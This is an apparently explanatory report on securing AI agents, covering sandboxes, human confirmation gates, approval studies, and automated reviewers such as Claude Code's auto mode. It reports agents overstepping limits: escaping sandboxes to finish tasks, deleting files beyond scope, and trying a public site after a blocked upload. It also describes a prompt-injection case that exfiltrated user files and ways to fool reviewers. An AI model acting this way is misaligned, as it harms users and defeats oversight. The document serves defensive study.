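Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It keeps the agent's changes separate from those files until the user accepts or rejects them. After each command, it saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of changed files, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong.

Undoing changes doesn't help once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS pauses access to sensitive paths and asks the user first. Suppose the agent builds a project and a malicious component tries to read the user's private key. An ordinary approval prompt would show only the build command, while YoloFS would show the key's path and hold the read until the user answered.

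In 11 test tasks, an ordinary command, such as one that formats code, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The changes in all three tasks were still awaiting the user's decision, so the real files were intact.

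Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex's sandbox stopped the command in all 11, but Codex then asked to run it outside the sandbox. That prompt showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user might well have approved it.

The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. This gave every agent a fair chance to discover the harm by reading the scripts first, but it also made a missing file easy to notice afterwards. An agent or user could more easily overlook a missing file among hundreds of legitimate changes.

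A second test used 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting one file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of decisions users had to make with Claude Code, but Codex required equally few with an ordinary sandbox. YoloFS's advantage over a sandbox is therefore that it shows the user more and can reverse more. Codex's result also gives some outside support to Anthropic's claim that sandboxing reduces prompts, although Codex and Claude Code differ in other ways too.

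### Where the boundary stops helping

The support-ticket agent has to change the live customer database. A sandbox can keep the agent's test commands away from that database, but it can't protect customer records from the tool that updates them. YoloFS can't either, because those records aren't files on the agent's machine.

CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, points out that the agent that altered a gym's booking system was limited in which service it could call but not in whose reservation it could change. Permission rules have to determine what an agent may do with a resource once the sandbox lets the agent reach it.

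Data can also leave through a service that the agent needs. Outside researchers reported such a flaw in Cowork, whose proxy had to allow traffic to Anthropic's service. A malicious file in a user's folder contained instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy permitted the upload because Anthropic's service was on its list of allowed destinations.

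Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy accept only requests that carry the session's own token. It now advises treating every function available at an allowed domain as something the agent may use. It also observed that the standard virtual machines and system-call filters had held up, while its own proxy had failed. The support agent could also leak data through email, and checking the mail server's name doesn't show whether a message contains another customer's history.

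Some tools run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not the built-in file tools or the separate programs that connect Claude Code to other services. If a user blocks a folder only in the sandbox settings, the agent may still be able to read it with a file tool. Anthropic therefore does not consider this sandbox enough for fully unattended work and recommends running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. No boundary is perfect, however, and Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes got out of a sandbox to finish a task.

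Exceptions to the sandbox weaken it further. Most database programs don't use Claude Code's proxy, so they can't connect from the sandbox even when the database is on the allowlist. Anthropic suggests running a script outside the sandbox if it needs the database. The script then has the user's full access to files and the network, and the agent may be able to edit it before it runs. Anthropic's example includes a rule that requires the user to approve every run, and Anthropic advises the user to review the script each time.

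## Asking a person to confirm

A confirmation gate is a point at which the harness holds an action until a person approves or rejects it. Anthropic's advice about the database script depends on one, because someone has to read the script before every run. The support-ticket agent's permission rules also include one. If the bakery asks for a new contact email, the rules neither allow nor deny the change, so the harness holds it until the manager approves or rejects it.

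Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production systems as of April and found that 15 relied on runtime approval, in which a person approves actions while the agent works. None relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Wang and colleagues argue that people can't be removed from these decisions, because a request like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and only the user can supply it. But they also call the current arrangements broken, because users who face dozens of prompts stop reading them. In August, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, citing evidence that people are bad at reviewing agents' actions.

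### The parts of a gate

Confirmation gates differ in what triggers them, what they show, who answers, what the answer covers and how long it remains valid. Most of the choices below appear in Wang and colleagues' survey.

| Part | Choice | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every command | People see too many prompts |
| | A command that needs to leave the sandbox | Nobody is asked about damage inside it |
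| | A match with a list of dangerous patterns | The list is never complete |
| What it shows | The raw command | The effect may be unclear |
| | A diff, which marks the changed lines in a file | It covers only file changes |
| | A plan | It leaves out the details of each call |
| Who answers | Whoever writes in the agent's chat | That may not be the owner |
| | The owner, on a separate device | It takes more effort |
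| What the answer covers | One exact call | Similar questions keep coming |
| | A tool, or the whole session | Later calls run unseen |
| How long it holds | One use | Similar questions keep coming |
| | Permanently ("always allow") | Permissions pile up |

Claude Code and Codex mostly prompt the user to approve single commands. Devin, another coding agent, has the user approve a plan and later the finished pull request, and LangChain lets the user edit a tool call's arguments before approving it. Diffs and plans give the user the most information, but the typical prompt shows a single line of raw command.

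An "Always allow" option is the most common way to reduce the number of prompts. Each time a user clicks it, the agent's permissions expand, and Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow them again. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

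Developers easily overlook who answers a confirmation request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the stranger who had requested it. The support agent would make the same mistake if it asked for approval by replying to the ticket.

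### How closely people read the prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly everything they are asked to confirm. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported 97%. When Claude presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time.

Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Users' settings are better evidence of how careful they are. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. The figure for plans suggests that people read them, but it doesn't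 show that they check for safety, since a user may reject a plan only because it's a clumsy way to fix a bug.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a fast assistant. However, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when reviewing requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

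Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about both. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews.

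Knowing about the danger didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how readily they approved actions. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review. These are correlations in self-reported data, so careful people may simply be more likely to inspect diffs.

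Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from automation bias, in which reviewers trust the system's output and stop forming their own view of the task. Both can lead reviewers to disengage, and they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. Outsiders cannot see any of this, because a tired reviewer's approvals look the same in the log as a careful one's.

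### Three tests of what people catch

Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but it never ran anything dangerous.

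The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, so their false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions they let through, was 86.4%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the classifier's alone.

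Anthropic was testing its own product and announced in the same article that the product would become the default, so it had an obvious interest in the result. The article doesn't give a false-positive rate for this experiment (the share of harmless actions that each reviewer blocked), so readers can't weigh the 89% against those mistakes. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. Still, the gap is so large that only a serious flaw in the study would close it.

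In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

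Yan compared three designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people decided only the ten actions that a model had passed on to them, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first wrote four rules of their own, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who had set their own limits did worst. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

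Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to the prompt. The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw there, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, a person had explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. Yan can't explain why the rule-writers approved more. The two groups aren't entirely comparable, because the rule-writers saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. The result was similar among those randomly assigned at the start.

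Choosing "ask" wasn't always sensible. None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with any task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. Before the simulated day, participants had also said what they would want in particular cases. When the assistant later asked about actions they had said it should never take, they approved 24 of 56.

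The problem in the second design was instead the human review. The model flagged every case of overreach for a person to check, but people approved 46% of them. Better detection doesn't help much if reviewers approve the actions it flags.

The third test was a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs, and the average player missed about a third of the threats.

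Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that went beyond the task's scope, such as reading stored credentials. The threat they missed most often, at 64.7%, was a script with the name of a routine project script, even though the game's log, above the prompt, showed that it would send data to an outside server.

Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine task. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

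### Why the catch rates are so far apart

| Study | Share of requests that were bad | What people knew | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | Someone was evaluating them | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | They were supervising an assistant | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | They were hunting for threats | About 66% |

People's expectations probably explain most of the difference. A player who approves everything in the game is wrong a third of the time and loses points, whereas a tester who approved everything in Anthropic's study was wrong once and faced no penalty. The testers had learned from dozens of harmless prompts during the session that approving was the right answer.

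Nobody could be as suspicious in ordinary work as in the game. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who blocks a fifth of harmless requests will stop about 200 of them for each dangerous one received. An agent interrupted that often isn't worth using, so reviewers become less strict and miss more dangerous requests.

The studies also differed in which actions they counted as bad. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. That call went beyond the task, but users can agree to extend a task, and many may have been glad of the call. Only seven of the 34 agreed to a public post saying that they were travelling. The 59.6% therefore partly measures what people wanted, which makes it a poor estimate of how often they would notice an attack.

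Anthropic's figure is probably the closest of the three for a developer who answers prompts all day. It is probably too pessimistic for a manager who sees two or three requests a day, each about a named customer, but nobody has tested that case.

Human supervision does help when people are paying attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent as it used websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with boxes already ticked. Together, they avoided more of the tricks than the agent did alone. But supervising tired people and narrowed their attention to part of the screen. The agents were early 2025 models, and newer ones may fall for fewer of these tricks.

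### What makes an approval valid

Even an attentive manager can approve the wrong action, because the agent might describe it falsely or the call might change after the manager has agreed to it. According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it commits to exactly the action that runs.

The second condition comes from payment law. European technical standards from 2018 require "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments, which ties the code that authorises a payment to the amount and the payee. The payer has to see both, and changing either invalidates the code. A thief who obtains the code for a €20 payment to a bookshop can't use it to authorise a different payment.

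Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up that applies this to tool calls. For a change to the bakery's contact email, it would work like this:

1. The agent outputs the call. A gateway, which runs on a separate machine that the agent can't alter, converts the call to a standard form Δ and stores it.
2. The gateway computes a digest h = H(Δ), where H is a hash function. The digest works as a fingerprint, so changing the customer number or the address gives a different h.
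3. The gateway builds an approval card from Δ and shows it on the manager's phone. The card lists the exact values. Any explanation from the agent sits in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. The manager approves, and the phone signs h together with an identifier for this one request.
5. The gateway runs the stored call and marks the approval as used. If the agent now submits different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

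Steps 2, 4 and 5 bind the approval to one call and let it work only once. In the tests, attacks that changed a call after approval or reused an old approval succeeded every time against a design where people approved a whole run or session, but never against Agent Step-Up. This is expected, since the approval can release only the stored call.

Common toolkits often lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, something other than the approver could change what ran after approval. In five, one approval could authorise the same action twice if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state. The default pause doesn't close these gaps, but developers can close some of them.

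Step 3 is trusted rendering, in which software outside the agent's control produces the text that the person reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden second recipient. If the agent writes the approval request, it can describe the rest of the email accurately but leave out the extra address. Kodathala and colleagues showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved it. When the gateway wrote the request from the actual call, both recipients appeared in the title and all 15 models refused.

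They also replayed 609 attack scenarios from AgentDojo in which the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the request, compared with 3% with the trusted card. All the attacks that succeeded with the card used actions that the policy allowed without confirmation.

The approver in that test was a program that compared the card with the task and was not subject to boredom. A second program accepted the agent's explanation whenever one was on the screen. With that program as the approver, the trusted card made no difference, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. A cautious designer would therefore leave the agent's explanation off the card, or at least collapse it.

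The two details used in payment law, payee and amount, aren't enough for most tool calls. An email, for example, can cause harm through its subject, body or extra recipients. When the confirmation card showed only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks got past a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences, compared with 6% for the full card.

The study had no human participants, so the 3% doesn't measure how often people would be fooled. Anthropic's experiment is less encouraging. Its testers saw the actual text of the dangerous command, with no false description, and 86.4% still approved it. Trusted rendering can help people notice a bad call only if they read it.

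An attacker can also wear the person down with repeated requests. Without limits, a compromised agent that flooded the simulated approver with requests won an approval every time. Agent Step-Up allows one pending request per session, restricts the request rate and locks the requester out after three refusals, but the floods still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Limits can't do more because the attacker still gets three chances. If a person misses a given trick one time in five, the attacker's success rate over three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

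### Designing for a tired reader

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that once reviewers have reached their limit, each further question uses up attention that the dangerous one will need. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with an approver who became more likely to say yes after each prompt:

| When the system asks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
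| Never | 62% |
| About every action | 35% |
| Only about amounts and new payees | 31% |

Asking selectively did slightly better than asking about everything, but 25 of its 31 points came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt, so cutting prompts mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. The ranking also changes with the assumed rate of fatigue. Fewer prompts help only if fixed rules or a sandbox handle the actions the person is no longer asked about.

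The support agent's rules already do much of this by sending the manager only changes to the account's own contact email or payment details. A company that sends the manager dozens of prompts a day should look for a rule that could settle most of them.

Letting people approve "similar" future actions is riskier than it looks. Agent Step-Up offers this option but fixes the recipient, account and other targets, and makes the permission expire. With a simulated approver who read the main fields, the success rate of attempts to misuse an earlier permission fell from 20% to zero. With a careless one, it rose from 30% to 70%, because one click now covered several actions. Yan suggests building narrower rules from past approvals, such as offering to allow messages to one recipient after the user has approved several. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead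 of preference, so software shouldn't turn them into a rule without asking.

The prompts that remain should show an action's effects instead of the command. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine-looking prompt to run a project's set-up script, where approval covers whatever the script contains. For the bakery, a useful prompt would show the customer's name, the old and new contact addresses, and a note that password resets will go to the new address. The note matters most, but the tool call doesn't contain it, so someone has to write it when they connect the tool.

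The company should also ask whether the manager is the right person to answer. The manager can confirm that the call matches the ticket, but can only guess whether a thief has stolen the bakery's password. The bakery can tell, so the company could check with it by writing to the old contact address or phoning a number already on file.

The 39% rejection rate suggests that approving a plan uses attention better than approving its steps one at a time. For the bakery's first ticket, the manager could have read three lines (change the address, correct the footer, reply to the customer) and approved them together. Timing matters too. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

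Approving a plan has its own weaknesses. The agent writes the plan, so it can mislead in the same way as an agent-written prompt. If the agent has already read a malicious ticket, the plan may include the attacker's step, phrased as routine account maintenance. The harness therefore has to check each later call against the plan, and a call with serious effects still needs its own approval that shows the exact values. Plans also go out of date when the agent discovers something new, and the person then has to approve a revised one.

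Most products could make refusal more useful. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. A developer who denies a command to delete a folder may not want the agent to touch that folder at all, but after a plain "no", the agent can still look for another way to delete the same files.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

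- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

None of this creates a general duty to approve every action. A company could meet much of the list with monitoring, a stop button and a way to reverse decisions. A company with a confirmation gate could still fall short if the reviewer gets hundreds of raw commands a day and has no realistic chance of understanding them.

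High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that updates addresses and answers billing questions would probably not be high-risk. It could be if the company let it decide which customers may pay on credit and some of those customers were private individuals.

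As adopted, the Act applies these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a company should check the version in force before relying on these dates.

Article 14 does require human confirmation for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

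## Automated review before execution

An automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks an agent's tool calls in place of a person. In Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 testers, its reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on. But the share of dangerous actions the reviewer misses varies greatly with what the user has said and how much of the session it can see.

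The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched on 24 March 2026 as an alternative to running the agent without any permission checks (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

### Which actions reach the reviewer

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user has specifically allowed | Runs at once |
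| 2 | Writing or editing files inside the project folder | Runs at once |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services | The reviewer decides |

If the support-ticket agent ran in auto mode, correcting the invoice footer would be in tier 2. Changing a customer's address and sending email would be in tier 3.

Auto mode suspends users' broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run one test command. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't think of. A setting sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer instead, which adds a short wait to each.

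### How the reviewer decides

The reviewer starts with a fast filter that reads the session and answers in a single token whether to block the action, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model rereads the same material with an instruction to reason carefully, and its new answer is final. The reasoning stage can therefore release an action that the filter blocked, but it can't catch one that the filter allowed.

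The criteria are written in plain English. In March, Anthropic released more than twenty rules for blocking actions, covering irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security, untrusted code and damage to other people's work. The reviewer is instructed to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to assess what the script does.

The current version applies its rules in this order:

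1. A "hard deny" rule blocks the action whatever the user has asked for. The built-in one covers sending data to outsiders.
2. A "soft deny" rule blocks a destructive action unless one of the next two steps applies.
3. An exception releases routine actions, such as installing a package that the project already lists.
4. Explicit intent releases an action that the user's message directly and specifically describes.

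The user authorises a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

The reviewer also needs information about which destinations belong to the company. By default, it treats only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies as trusted, and administrators describe any other trusted destinations in prose. Claude Code ignores such descriptions in the project's own settings files, because otherwise anyone who could change the repository could write themselves an exception.

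These defaults can change. In March they blocked a push straight to the main branch, but according to the current guide, auto mode now allows it, while still checking for force pushes and secrets in the code. A company that counts on a developer to accept each pull request therefore needs its own rule. A rule that requires a person's approval for commands beginning with "git push" can miss some pushes, because the agent can put an option between the two words.

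### What the reviewer doesn't see

Before the reviewer reads a session, the harness removes the agent's prose and all tool results. The user's messages, the tool calls, and the project's standing instructions remain.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes tool results because injected text mainly arrives through them. If a web page contains instructions to send a file of passwords to some address for "validation", the reviewer never receives the page, but it can still reject a call that sends passwords to a stranger.

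Anthropic tried other combinations. Adding the prose and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. When shown only the tool calls, the reviewer had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Without tool results, the reviewer can't check facts that appear only in them. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a query or invented it. Anthropic has since had the harness supply some of the missing facts. For example, the reviewer now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

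The gap is serious for the support-ticket agent. When the manager says "deal with this ticket", the reviewer receives a call that changes a customer's contact email. It can't check whether that customer wrote the ticket, so it can't distinguish the bakery's request from the attacker's. The agent's permission rules can separate the two by login, so the company can reserve the reviewer for calls that no simple rule can decide, such as an unfamiliar shell command.

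The agent still reads the tool results, so auto mode has a separate detector that scans them for injected instructions and adds a warning when it finds any. To succeed, an attack must evade the detector or persuade the agent despite the warning, and then produce a call that the reviewer accepts.

The reviewer can also miss unauthorised actions when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so anything that agent requests looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the handover, when it can still compare the assignment with the user's request. It checks the second agent's actions again at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

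### After a denial

When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues. The harness returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to get around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.

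After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode stops and hands over to a person. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated script, the run ends.

Long tasks would be impractical if every denial ended the session. Even if the reviewer blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, a task with 200 reviewed actions has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰).

### Error rates in March

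Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most mistaken blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those cases came from agents that were trying to help.

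The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to detect too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the dangerous action, such as a force push or deletion, but treated a related request as consent. A user who asks to "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to overwrite shared history. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

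### What the rates mean for 100,000 actions

Suppose 100,000 actions reach the reviewer and 100 of them are dangerous. With a false-negative rate of 17%, the reviewer blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and lets 17 through. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 93 | 83 |
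| Dangerous actions let through | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 1% | 17% |

The reasoning stage prevents about 8,100 mistaken blocks but lets through about ten additional dangerous actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those ten actions could do, which the rates don't measure.

Even with both stages, only about one block in six is correct, so people who review the denials may start overriding them out of habit. The proportion of correct blocks falls as agents improve. If only ten of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would stop about eight of them and block about 400 harmless ones, so only 2% of its blocks would be correct.

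The figure of 17 also holds only if the agent gives up after one denial. If it tried three versions of a dangerous action, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would get through 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, of the time. Verdicts on similar actions are probably correlated, which would lower that percentage, but the added risk from retries is why the instruction not to work around a block matters.

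### Anthropic's later figures

By August, Anthropic had two results besides the 89% catch rate from the comparison with testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the repository it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

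The other result comes from real sessions in May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

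The miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% come from different sets of actions, so they don't show a steady improvement.

### When the user leaves the scope unclear

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The user's goal is always clear, but the request leaves open which things the agent may act on, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable.

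The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of those that went beyond what the benchmark authorised, 81.0% went ahead, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits to project files, which are in tier 2 and so were not reviewed. When the expected command for a clean-up job was missing, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing the underlying files. The miss rate in clean-up tasks of this kind was 92.9%.

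The reviewer did little better on the 160 actions it did see. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions (a 70.3% miss rate) and 31.9% of the harmless ones. Blocking 30% of actions at random would have done about as well. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues investigated why automated reviewers miss out-of-scope actions. They ran the same tasks on recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete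 old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, but the benchmark permits deleting only the user's own.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as one project and one owner, and submitted the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
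|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

On these tasks, the reviewer often failed to block deletions based on vague requests and agents that guessed which job the user meant. It is fair to fault the reviewer for this even though nobody stated a rule against either, because Anthropic's own examples from March include both as things it should block.

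Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to do much better only because it refused to answer at the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. In another set of tasks, Opus 5.5 blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, compared with 23 for the usual model.

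Yang and colleagues also measured how hiding tool results affects review, testing nine models as reviewers under a common procedure with the scope stated. When the agent cancelled a job by its number, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool results and 4% with them, because only the results showed who owned the job. No attacker had planted anything in those results, so the test doesn't show how much protection Anthropic's design gains by hiding them.

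Stating the scope helped even more before the reviewer was involved. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But Yang and colleagues derived those sentences from the benchmark's answers, and a busy user would probably write less complete ones. For the support agent, a developer can write the sentence once: "Change only the record of the customer who opened this ticket."

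A command can be unsafe even when the user clearly requested it, because it may do more than anyone expects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One was a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other was a database update that also deleted three tables. A short report of each command's actual effects gave a reviewer enough evidence to block both. The agent then completed each task safely, in the second case by backing up the database and running only the necessary part of the update. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

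### Tests with prompt injection

In July, Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against injections on Anthropic's commission. It made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, whose goals included stealing data and committing fraud. Anthropic reported these attack success rates:

| Agent | Without permission checks | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
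| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models succeeded. But without it, the average success rate was already only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence of what automated review can add, since it prevented more than two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figures may already be out of date.

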